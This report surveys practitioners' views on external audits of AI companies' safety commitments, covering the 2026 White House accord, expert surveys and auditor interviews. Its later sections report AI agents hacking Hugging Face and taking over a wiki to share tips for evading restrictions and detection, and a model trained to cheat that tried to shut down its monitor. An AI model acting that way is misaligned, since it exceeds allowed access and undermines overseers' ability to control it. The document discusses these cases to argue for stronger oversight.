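# Should external auditors check whether AI companies keep their accountability commitments? The views of AI practitioners

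## What is audited, by whom, and against which promises

An AI audit is an examination of an AI system, or of the company behind it, to judge whether it meets some standard. The standard can be a law, a technical norm or a promise the company made. AI companies have made many promises, including to test their models for dangerous abilities, limit the risks they find and report failures. Practitioners who build, test and audit these systems disagree about who should check that the companies keep their promises. The checker could be a firm the company hires, the company's own staff, the government, or outsiders who have no agreement with the company. Six large American companies have promised to use both an outside firm and their own staff, and they have until the end of December 2026 to hire the outside firm.

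### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of the six companies signed a two-page document titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", better known as the White House accord. ("Frontier" models are the most capable ones.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives who signed: Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and xAI's Elon Musk. By December the White House was listing Musk's company as SpaceX.

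The six companies promised four layers of control. The first is a set of internal controls, through which each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, watches for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and keeps the models from breaking into other people's computer systems. The second is an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether someone fixes the problems they reveal. The third is outside auditors. The fourth is an independent committee of the board of directors, which hears from the other three.

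In the text of the accord reproduced by Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), each company must "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who will assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The company decides what its controls are intended to do, so a developer with weak controls that run as designed would seem to pass. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, similarly objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord does not specify who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour.

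For two months the accord had no deadlines either. On 3 December, officials from the administration's AI task force met the six companies and agreed on some. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have the independent board committee meet to review compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) adds that the pledges are still voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet the hiring deadline even if its auditor never delivers a report.

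The December wording also makes the auditor's job less clear. In the White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agree to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". In September the auditor's task was to check the controls, which is different from monitoring a model. The change may just be loose drafting, and the press coverage does not settle it. In Stan's table of deadlines, the internal team does the monitoring, but in the headline of the same article, the auditors do. A company choosing an auditor this month still has to decide which of the two jobs it wants done.

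There is no penalty for breaking these commitments. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the parties announced no enforcement mechanism and that Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Trump praised the companies' self-policing and doubted that outsiders could do much, since it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". Zuckerberg called the accord a start. The signatories acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Londono (2026), of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomes the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path towards self-regulation, but lists questions it leaves open.

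### Kinds of promise

An accountability commitment is any stated promise or legal duty of an AI company about how it will manage risk, test its systems, report on them or answer for them. The accord is a voluntary pledge, the least binding kind. The British and South Korean governments announced other voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists three outcomes that companies should achieve under them. A company that breaks a voluntary pledge damages its reputation but perhaps faces no other consequence, unless a regulator decides that the broken promise deceived customers.

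A safety framework is more specific. It is a company's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a set level of danger. Typically, the company promises that if tests show a model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, it will put certain safeguards in place before release. An auditor can check this promise because it includes a test, a threshold and a date. But the company writes the framework and can rewrite it, so the auditor has to establish which version applied on the relevant date.

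Contracts bind a company to a particular counterparty, who can sue or take their business elsewhere. A corporate customer may require an accountant's report on a supplier's data security before buying. Companies also make agreements with governments. giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* describes one from May 2026, under which Google, Microsoft and xAI let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation assess early versions of their models before public release.

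Laws apply whether or not the company agrees. Since 2023 New York City has barred employers from using automated hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how the software selects or scores men and women and people of different races. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so the state can enforce what began as a voluntary policy. Some state laws and bills go further and provide for independent verification organisations, private bodies that a state recognises to verify compliance.

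What an auditor can do depends at least as much on a commitment's wording as on its legal force. The accord's phrase "robust internal controls" gives an auditor very little to hold a company to, much less than a voluntary promise to run a named test before every release.

### Compliance reviews, model evaluations and certificates

People use the word "audit" for at least three activities, and they often argue about one while picturing another.

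In a compliance review, the reviewer checks whether a company did what it promised in a named commitment by reading records, comparing dates and interviewing staff. The board committees that are to meet by the end of January will do this kind of review when they consider whether their companies have complied with the accord. The reviewers will be the companies' own directors.

A model evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. The evaluator might give the model hacking tasks and count how many it completes, or try to persuade it to help with a chemical weapon. Examples include the Commerce Department's testing of early models and the pre-release vetting for which the White House drew up a framework in the summer of 2026. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the administration had no plans to reveal the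 framework beyond a select group of companies, so outsiders cannot judge it.

Whether a company keeps its commitments and whether its model is safe are separate questions. Suppose a company's framework promises a test for biological risk before each release, and the company skips the test. If the model turns out to be harmless, an evaluator who tests it later will find nothing wrong, and only someone with access to the company's records will learn that it broke its promise. Another company might run every test it promised and pass a compliance review, even though its model does damage of a kind that nobody had thought to test for.

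Certification is a statement by some body that a company or product meets a published standard. Desai gives an example from 2026, a joint offering from the American accountants' institute, the AICPA, and a company called AIUC. It combines a SOC 2 examination, an established kind of report on how a firm protects its customers' data, with certification against AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that involves technical tests and quarterly retests. Whoever writes the standard sets the criteria, so a certificate can reassure a buyer without showing whether the developer has kept to its own safety framework.

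Some proposals deliberately combine these activities. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage defines frontier AI auditing as verifying developers' safety and security claims and evaluating their systems and practices against relevant standards. This involves much more than a hacking test, and someone who supports one may not support the other.

### The four possible checkers

An internal auditor is an employee who checks the company's work and reports to its management or board. The accord's second layer calls for a team of them. They can see more than anyone else on this list, but they depend on the company for their salaries.

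A hired auditor is an outside firm or non-profit that works under an agreement with the company it audits, whether or not the company pays it. The agreement determines what the auditor may see and publish. The accord's third layer is about hired auditors, since it calls for companies to "partner with" or "hire" them. One type, the embedded assessor, works inside the company with some of the access that employees have. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies that have called for such arrangements, though Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight.

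A public inspector is a body that examines companies as part of a government or under a government's authority. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) write that governments can evaluate and audit advanced AI themselves, support a market of private auditors, or do both. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is a borderline case. It belongs to the government, but it tested the models described above because their developers agreed to let it. None of the accord's four layers gives a public inspector a role.

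The last candidate is an outsider, such as a journalist, academic or campaign group, who examines a system without any agreement with the company. In 2016, for example, reporters at ProPublica obtained the scores that a commercial program had given to thousands of people arrested in one Florida county, and compared them with who went on to face new charges. The reporters didn't need the company's approval, but the company didn't have to show them how the program worked. The accord doesn't provide for such outsiders either.

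Strictly, "external auditor" covers the last three of these, since all three come from outside the company. In news coverage of the accord, the term means a hired auditor.

### Two meanings of "third-party"

The phrase "third-party audit" is especially confusing. Academics who study audits of algorithms tend to call a company auditing itself the first party, a contractor it hires the second party, and an auditor with no contract with the company the third party. By this definition, ProPublica was a third-party auditor, but an accounting firm on retainer is a second party.

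Policymakers, companies and most evaluators use "third-party" for any independent outside body, including one the company hires. The NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, already used the term this way in *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), where independent external "third-party evaluations" include both audits and attempts to make a model misbehave. The usage is clearest in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of September 2026 with more than 100 signatories. The signatories want every frontier company to arrange for "third-party" evaluators to work inside it. AI companies must not own or govern the evaluating organisation or have other significant business with it, and no payment may depend on what it finds. These conditions would still allow a company to pay the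 evaluator a flat fee, and an academic who counts parties would call that evaluator a second party.

When a survey finds that practitioners favour "third-party audits", the meaning of that finding depends on how the questionnaire defined the term. Support for audits by unaffiliated academics is poor evidence of trust in the firms that Google and OpenAI are about to hire, and vice versa.

### Who counts as a practitioner

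In this report, an AI practitioner is someone whose job is to build, evaluate, audit or govern AI systems, such as a machine-learning engineer, a compliance officer at a bank that uses AI to screen loans, or a partner at an audit firm. Practitioners know things about audits that outsiders do not, and they have something to gain or lose from whether external auditors check AI companies' commitments.

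An audit costs developers money, delays their releases, and creates a risk that secrets leak or that a bad finding ends up in court. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* collects comments from industry groups, most of which wanted to keep audits optional. The Developers Alliance wrote that "AI accountability measures should be voluntary, and risk should be self-assessed", and TechNet, another trade group, thought it premature to mandate independent audits. Six developers have since promised to hire outside auditors, but this is only a small change in the industry's position, because the accord is voluntary and the trade groups mainly opposed compulsion. Individual engineers may disagree with their employers, and some would presumably welcome an outsider who could back up a warning that management had ignored.

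Internal auditors have reasons both to support and to oppose a requirement for outside audits. It can give their findings more weight, but it can also expose sloppy work, since their assessments are among the first things an outside auditor will ask to see.

Hired auditors have a commercial interest. Avani Desai, who found the gap in the accord's wording, runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, and proposes remedies including minimum qualifications for assessors and, where appropriate, accreditation. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another working auditor argues that a credible audit market protects the public and keeps rivals from undercutting careful auditors. Both may well be right, and auditors are well placed to know how audits go wrong. But they are also likely to want more auditing, under rules their own firms already meet.

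Independent researchers and non-profits mostly have no product to sell, but they want access to models and records, freedom to publish and, often, funding. Miles Brundage co-founded AVERI, a non-profit think tank, with the stated aim of making third-party auditing of frontier AI "effective and universal". Evaluators who sign a letter asking companies to let evaluators in would themselves benefit from that access. Academics with no contract have the most freedom to criticise, but their profession rewards finding a striking fault more than reporting a clean result.

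Many of the accord's best-known critics and defenders belong to none of these groups. Wheeler and Londono are at policy institutes and Aswad is a legal scholar, so their readings of the text are useful for understanding what the companies promised but are little evidence of what practitioners think.

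## What AI practitioners say in surveys and interviews

Practitioners mostly want outsiders to check AI companies, at least when researchers ask in general terms. But nobody appears to have asked them whether external auditors should check that companies keep their accountability commitments. The closest evidence comes from two surveys (2021 and 2023), long interviews with working auditors, and two public statements by AI company staff in 2026. In the 2023 survey, experts supported outside tests of models more strongly than outside reviews of how a company governs itself. In the interviews, many auditors had doubts about the audits they were doing.

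### Should the law require audits?

The 2021 survey appears in *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini. They collected 152 responses in September and October 2021, about a year before ChatGPT came out. Fifty-six respondents had taken part in an audit of an AI system. The others were mostly researchers and advocates, and only three people described themselves as regulators.

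Nearly all respondents (95%) thought that regulation should require AI audits, though 53% wanted this only for high-stakes systems and 42% for all AI systems. Respondents ranked a law requiring audits first among 13 possible regulatory measures, followed by a duty to tell people when an automated system is making decisions about them, and then systematic reporting of harm.

This is strong support for compulsory audits, but it doesn't settle who should do them. As the paper reports it, respondents said whether the law should require audits, and the word "independent" appears only in the researchers' own recommendation. In another result that may bear on who should do the audits, 77% thought a good audit needs an external qualitative risk assessment, and 79% thought it needs an internal one. If "external" here describes the assessor, most respondents wanted both kinds of assessor.

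The audits these people knew were mainly tests of particular systems. The auditors among them had worked on hiring, insurance, credit and social media, and for state and local governments. Of the 46 who described what they examine, 78% looked at a system's accuracy or fairness on sample data, 65% checked whether it met legal and regulatory requirements, and 52% looked at the company's working environment and engineering process. The legal checks were something like a compliance review, but against the law rather than a company's own promises, and safety frameworks for frontier models did not yet exist.

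The researchers also interviewed leaders in the field, whose answers help explain why auditors wanted audits to be mandatory. Several people said that companies would rather not know what an audit would find. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran an auditing firm called Parity, said that legal teams tend to feel safer if the company doesn't know how much its models discriminate. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, a research group, said that lawyers would block even internal audits to keep "plausible deniability around harm". An internal audit lead at a social media company said that a company that finds a problem then has to fix it. The surveyed auditors said that their two biggest barriers were reluctant companies and cost. If they are right, voluntary audits will mostly cover companies that expect to do well.

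Most respondents (89%) agreed that companies don't act on ethical problems with AI unless they face public pressure. One interviewee, an internal audit lead whose job was to raise problems within a technology company, said the best way to get a problem attended to was to have the press report on it.

Respondents were much less keen on accrediting auditors. Seventy-five people ranked it last, and it was among the three lowest-ranked measures, along with a central body to oversee AI systems and certificates for systems that pass an audit. Costanza-Chock and colleagues nevertheless recommended considering accreditation, because many auditors worried that their peers' work wasn't rigorous.

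Self-interest could explain part of this pattern, since a law requiring audits would bring auditors customers, while a licence would add to their costs and may shut some of them out. But nearly two-thirds of the respondents were not auditors and had less to gain from more auditing. The researchers also acknowledged a principled objection to licences, which is that they could exclude journalists, academics and community groups who are good at exposing harmful systems.

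Respondents split almost evenly on how tightly the law should define an audit, with 47% wanting regulation to spell out what an audit involves and 53% wanting it to give only standards and guidelines. O'Sullivan feared that if a law merely demanded "audits", there would be "a whole rush of disingenuous businesses" offering them. Cathy O'Neil, who runs the auditing firm ORCAA, feared the opposite, that lawmakers would define audits too narrowly. The White House accord of 2026 is voluntary, but it has the gap that worried O'Sullivan, since it calls for an auditor without saying who qualifies.

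Most respondents (82%) also wanted the law to require disclosure of audit results. Of all respondents, 42% wanted auditors to release everything, including code and methods, while 39% wanted only the key metrics. But when the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, only seven supplied any documentation, and four supplied results. Several auditors said they had signed confidentiality agreements with clients, and O'Neil said that clients "simply won't hire me" if she insisted on publishing. Auditors in that position have a good reason to want a legal duty to disclose, because clients could not then avoid disclosure by hiring a more discreet competitor.

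The 95% figure describes people already engaged with auditing in 2021, so it is weak evidence about the people who build AI systems. Of the 152 respondents, 57 came from a list of people the researchers had identified as involved in auditing. The other 95 came through public posts on social media and the newsletter of the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against harmful AI. People who read that newsletter and give up time for a survey about audits probably care about audits more than most AI engineers do. The sample was also 59% American and included just one auditor each from Africa, Asia and South America.

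### Model audits and governance audits

Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, surveyed experts about the companies that now make most of the commitments. They invited 92 experts, and 51 responded between 26 April and 8 May 2023. About half of the respondents worked at AI labs. Respondents rated 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do, on a scale from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The researchers used this term for companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks), including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta.

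Fifty of the 51 respondents agreed that labs "should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models", 43 of them strongly. The average score was 1.80, one of the highest in the survey, and lab staff were as supportive as the other respondents. The word "commission" implies that the lab chooses the auditor and makes an agreement with it, so the result shows support for auditors hired by the labs.

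But a lab could pass a model audit after breaking several promises. Another statement in the survey, that labs should commission third-party audits of their governance structures, comes closer to a compliance review. Of the 37 people who answered, 32 agreed, but only 17 strongly, and the average score was 1.34. The experts seem to have been lukewarm about governance audits, though only one disagreed.

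Schuett and colleagues suggest that governance audits may have scored lower than model audits because they are less well known. That is plausible, but the researchers did not ask respondents for their reasons. The comparison is also imperfect because the statement about governance was optional, and 14 people who rated model audits skipped it.

Even this statement isn't really about whether labs keep their promises. A governance auditor could do a good job of establishing who can stop a release and whether the safety team can go directly to the board, without asking whether the lab ran the tests it promised in its safety framework for its latest model. Someone who saw little value in reviewing organisation charts might still want an outsider to check the test records, and the survey results don't separate these views.

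Another problem is that the experts agreed with almost every statement. A majority backed 49 of the 50, and only 4.5% of all ratings expressed disagreement. Governance audits scored slightly below the average of 1.39, even though 86% of those who rated them supported them. The researchers suspected that their abstract wording raised agreement, since they did not specify how or when labs should do each thing. The public responds similarly to general wording. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 89% of US adults supported requiring independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment.

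People can easily support an audit when nobody mentions the price, the delay or who will read the findings, so the ranking of the statements is probably more informative than the level of support for any one of them. Model audits ranked third out of 50 and governance audits ranked 31st.

The lab staff in this survey were not typical employees either. The researchers chose people for their expertise in AI safety and governance and acknowledged that they had probably favoured people they knew. Of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named, 11 listed Google DeepMind as their affiliation and one listed Anthropic. The results for lab staff may therefore strongly reflect the views of safety and policy researchers at a single company.

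### Which checker do they prefer?

Neither survey required respondents to choose between an external auditor, an internal team and a government inspector. Respondents to the 2023 survey could support all three, and most supported every kind of check listed. The average scores for each check still allow a rough comparison.

| What AI labs should do | Share who agree | Average, everyone | Lab staff | Academics | Civil society |
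|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission third-party model audits | 98% | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| Report accidents and near misses to governments and other labs | 96% | 1.72 | 1.71 | 1.73 | 1.64 |
| Publish results of outside scrutiny, with some exceptions | 89% | 1.42 | 1.59 | 1.50 | 1.40 |
| Commission third-party governance audits | 86% | 1.34 | 1.30 | 1.57 | 1.20 |
| Have an internal audit team | 86% | 1.29 | 1.12 | 1.73 | 1.36 |
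| Give independent researchers access to released models | 84% | 1.22 | 1.38 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Notify a government before releasing a powerful model | 73% | 0.90 | 0.55 | 1.45 | 1.00 |
| Let researchers from other labs examine models before release | 59% | 0.72 | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

Practitioners gave outside governance audits and internal audit teams almost the same score, which suggests they had no clear preference between the two for checking how a company manages risk. They strongly preferred outsiders only for examining the model. The survey described an internal audit team as one that assesses whether the lab's risk management works, is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. This is close to the second layer of the White House accord. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues found no public sign that any of the labs had such a team.

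Notifying a government before a release got less support, averaging 0.55 among lab staff and 1.45 among academics. The groups were small, however, and none of the differences between groups on individual statements was statistically significant. Lab staff may have been wary because a notice can become a request for permission, but they also gave an average of 1.71 to reporting accidents and near misses to governments and other labs, so they did not object in general to sharing information with officials. None of the 50 statements proposed that a government should inspect a company, so the survey doesn't show what practitioners thought of government inspectors.

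In the 2021 survey, 73% of respondents thought that oversight of AI audits should be spread among government agencies that each specialise in one industry, rather than given to one central body. A journalist who audits algorithms told the researchers that expertise in the relevant field was very important. The survey result is about who should regulate the auditors, so someone could favour specialist agencies and still want private firms to do the audits.

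Perhaps the most direct answer to this report's question came from an online workshop that Schuett and colleagues held on 5 May 2023 for the people they had invited to their survey. Twenty-one people attended. When asked how to make progress on best practices, some participants suggested that a third party make sure labs followed them. They added that a third party could voice concerns more freely, presumably because it wouldn't be criticising its own employer. This would amount to an external compliance review, though of industry practices rather than each company's promises. The researchers don't record how many people supported the idea or whether anyone objected.

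Workshop participants also gave a reason for companies to resist: if a lab identifies and discloses a risk, someone may use that information against it in court. O'Sullivan and Whittaker had described much the same fear in their interviews for the earlier study. That study was mostly about other kinds of AI system, so the fear of liability is probably fairly general.

### What auditors say about their own audits

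Surveys show what people approve of in principle. In interviews, auditors describe what happens when a company gives them access, and many are unimpressed by it.

For *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*, Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez (2024) interviewed 34 people from 23 organisations in seven countries between April and August 2022. Eighteen of the organisations audited other companies, and five had internal auditors. Fourteen did governance audits, which examine how a company develops its AI systems and who is responsible for them. This makes the interviewees more relevant to compliance reviews than people who only test software for bias. Some of them already checked companies against something like promises. One internal auditor in Spain described a mandatory pre-launch assessment of products, with specific questions about each of the company's five principles.

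Most interviewees said that companies commission audits because of regulation, and many also mentioned reputation. A British auditor explained that companies can pursue only some of their many priorities. A Canadian thought there was "probably no greater motivator" than the approach of regulators. Others were more sceptical about the force of law. An American auditor said that Europe's data protection rules had prompted very little effort years after they were adopted, and expected companies to feel no pressure from AI rules for some time. Some auditors described clients who were sincerely committed to ethical AI, or who wanted an audit for public relations and then found that it improved their models.

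These accounts fit the 2021 survey, in which auditors ranked compulsory audits first. They come from people who sell audits and would profit from regulation. But an auditor gains nothing by saying that clients care mainly about the law, and would market audits better by saying that they pay for themselves.

Many of the same auditors said that they might not be doing "true" auditing at all, because the job blurred into consulting. Some worried about their independence. External auditors often hoped for further work from the client, and several were also tasked with building models for it to improve accuracy or reduce bias. An auditor who has built part of a system is badly placed to judge it. The audit reports went almost entirely to people inside the client company, so a company that broke its own principles could usually keep the finding private.

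Many companies also had little for an auditor to examine. A British auditor said that clients were "nowhere near ready to perform audits" because they had no system for governing AI. An American said that no one at the companies could locate the data or the people who had decided on trade-offs. This is a serious problem for a compliance review, which depends on such records. Another American auditor thought that outsiders would struggle to find the right solutions in large organisations unless they could embed themselves completely. In 2026, frontier companies began to promise embedded assessors, which would give outsiders something close to that.

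Schiff and colleagues see external auditing as a profession at an early stage, not a failed one, in which auditors have to invent their own methods and interpret vague rules for their clients. That was a reasonable reading in 2022, when the EU's AI Act was still a draft. However, all the interviewees came from the private sector, and the study includes little about journalists and campaigners who audit companies without permission.

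Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) included these outsiders in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, interviewing 35 people who carry out audits or build audit tools at technology companies, universities, government agencies, non-profits and news organisations. They asked mainly about tools and obstacles, and opinions on who should check companies came up along the way, so it is impossible to count how many interviewees held each view. The researchers also found people through their own professional contacts, and all the interviewees were in North America and Europe.

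Several of those interviewees distrusted audits that depend on the company's cooperation. A civil society auditor said that companies usually admit only people who are "willing to say nice things" about the technology. Another interviewee reported that an audit target had blocked publication of the results, and a third that a target had unduly restricted an audit's scope. A journalist argued that inside access "can actually be a trap" because an insider's view is so limited. The journalist preferred to study a system's outputs from outside, because the outputs are what affect people.

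This argument is strong for many of the systems that journalists study. If an algorithm treats poor neighbourhoods worse than rich ones, an outsider with enough data can show it, whatever the company says. The argument is much weaker for accountability commitments, because the evidence of a skipped test is usually in the company's own records. The journalist's warning still applies to anyone who gets access to those records, since a company can choose which ones to show.

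Interviewees also gave reasons other than credibility for using outside auditors. One civil society auditor said that organisations often hire a contractor for an audit because they worry about their legal liability if they do it themselves. One interviewee raised the risk that a company would retaliate against employees whose findings it disliked. This risk is smaller for outside auditors, who could lose a client but not a job at the company.

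Some of the people Ojewale and colleagues interviewed also wanted policymakers to clarify what an audit is for and what should happen afterwards. One civil society auditor was nervous about how quickly lawmakers were adopting the language of auditing without saying what auditors should look for. The same person thought that designing the "consequences and penalties" should matter as much as designing the audit. Someone at a large technology company wanted regulators to set a legal minimum, specify precise ways to meet it, and list ideal practices separately. Another interviewee thought that insurance and liability might work better than regulation, because they would force companies to engage. None of these interviewees seems to think that appointing an auditor is enough, and most of the auditors in the 2021 survey had seen companies ignore their recommendations.

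### What AI company staff asked for in 2026

No known survey from 2025 or 2026 covers practitioners' views on compliance reviews by outsiders. A large one would be possible. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, which they believe is a record. They wanted to learn whether the public debate and technology companies' priorities reflect what researchers think. The 51 experts surveyed in 2023 were a much smaller group, and they answered before most of today's safety frameworks existed.

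More recent evidence comes from statements that employees chose to sign. The largest is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July 2026 petition with 1,171 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies. Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the early signatories came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They include senior figures such as Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and many ordinary engineers and researchers.

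The signatories worry that AI systems will soon automate AI research, and that progress will then be too fast for people to understand or control the results. They want the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They say competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

The petition does not call for external audits or mention any kind of verification. The closest it comes is a remark that society may need more time to "strengthen oversight". Any joint slowdown would presumably need someone to confirm that each company had slowed down, because a company that cheated would gain a lead. Many signatories may well have had this in mind. In a personal comment, John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped that labs would start designing ways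 to coordinate voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Laura Weidinger, a research scientist at Google, warned against a race "without assurances on governance, safety or the technology serving the public interest". But neither of them said who should provide the assurance. The petition is good evidence that many AI company employees think their employers can't manage the pace of development alone, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they trust hired auditors.

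Three former OpenAI employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, have been much more specific. In October 2026, a week after OpenAI dismissed them, they published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at the company. All three had worked on safety and alignment (making AI systems behave as intended). By their count, 394 OpenAI employees had signed the July petition. They credit Jasmine Wang with coining the term "pacing".

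The letter's first recommendation is that OpenAI must "adhere to last month's public commitments to embed third-party safety auditors". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to end its work with METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, or to give external auditors much less access.

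Korbak and colleagues argue that safety staff see risks first but need outside experts to help them work out what to do. On this view, external auditors in turn depend on safety staff, because an embedded assessor learns little if employees are afraid to talk. The letter therefore also asks OpenAI to set out clearly how its staff may work with outside safety organisations. The three say that such contact had been normal at the company and that their dismissal has left former colleagues unsure what they are allowed to do.

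Their experience is especially relevant because few people have seen outside scrutiny of a frontier company so closely. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact during a 2026 investigation into an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, where he studied whether AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. Wang had led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute.

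They are also parties to a dispute. OpenAI seems to have dismissed them at least partly over their dealings with outsiders and the handling of confidential information. The three deny wrongdoing and say they acted within the company's norms, and they have an obvious interest in presenting close work with outsiders as essential to safety. Their careers before OpenAI may have inclined them to that view anyway. Three people also cannot speak for the hundreds of colleagues who signed the petition. But if the three are right that staff have become afraid to speak, those colleagues' silence does not show that they disagree.

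## The case for external auditors

The three former OpenAI employees wanted the company to keep its existing promise about external auditors. Other practitioners have tried to explain why an AI company should make such a promise. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of a whole company, covering its models, security and decision-making. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes a narrower review, in which an outsider checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September, Amodei (2026) wants every frontier company to admit assessors who remain there, which in one respect goes further than either proposal.

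These three sources are not independent. Five people worked on both papers, and the contributors to the 2026 paper include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which would probably do some of the auditing. Amodei runs Anthropic, which has since become a client. All of them mainly defend hired auditors.

### Why a company's own report is not enough

An AI company decides what to publish about its safety work, and outsiders mostly can't see what it leaves out. The company gains from looking careful, because that attracts customers and may keep regulators away. If these premises hold, the company's own account is weak evidence that it kept its promises, even if everything in it is true.

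Amodei concedes much of this. Anthropic's reports on its models already run to hundreds of pages, but he admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026). Brundage and colleagues also complain that public information rarely reveals "whether negative findings were softened or withheld", and they think outsiders are right to distrust companies that are "checking their own homework". *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) had already raised the problem of self-reporting and recommended research into how to organise and fund third-party audits of AI.

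In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that researchers later found OpenAI had "kept quiet" about an earlier incident. Its agents had taken over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used it to swap tips for avoiding restrictions and detection. Anyone relying on OpenAI's own disclosures would have known about only one of at least two incidents. An auditor with access to the company's incident records would have had a good chance of finding the other, but that would have helped the public only if the auditor was free to disclose it.

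Companies do sometimes publish embarrassing results. Ball describes an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a model on tasks that rewarded cheating, then reported that the model had tried to shut down the program monitoring it. But a company loses much less by admitting that a deliberately damaged research model misbehaved than by admitting that it skipped a test it had promised to run.

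### How companies have scored on their promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned eight commitments that companies had made to the Biden administration, starting in 2023, into a detailed scoring guide. They used it to score 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed about its behaviour. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies scored worst on the promise to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

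Those zeros mean that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept its promise. A company with excellent security that never discussed it would score zero, and one that wrote at length about mediocre security might do quite well. So the study does not show that 11 companies left their models unguarded, only that, two years after the first companies made these promises, the public could not tell whether most of them had kept this one. For someone arguing for external auditors, this may be more useful than a finding of poor security, because an auditor could find out whether a company had kept its promise.

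By May 2025, 12 companies had published safety frameworks, but Homewood and colleagues name only two, Anthropic and G42, that had committed to commissioning outside reviews of whether they followed them. Three days before Amodei's essay, however, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing. The institute would have evaluated the model, not Anthropic's compliance with its framework, but the refusal shows how much a voluntary arrangement leaves to the company.

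### Evidence too sensitive to publish

Supporters of external auditors argue that making companies publish more, instead of letting them choose what to publish, can't work for some of the most important promises. To know whether a company protects its models from thieves, somebody has to see how the protection works, and publishing those details would help the thieves. Much of the material also takes expertise to understand. So for the public to know reliably whether the company kept its promise, an expert people can trust has to inspect the evidence in private and publish a conclusion.

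According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company admitted METR because it could not publish all the information about its safety work. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies in other industries routinely open confidential records to financial auditors, prospective buyers and penetration testers, who break into a client's systems to find weaknesses.

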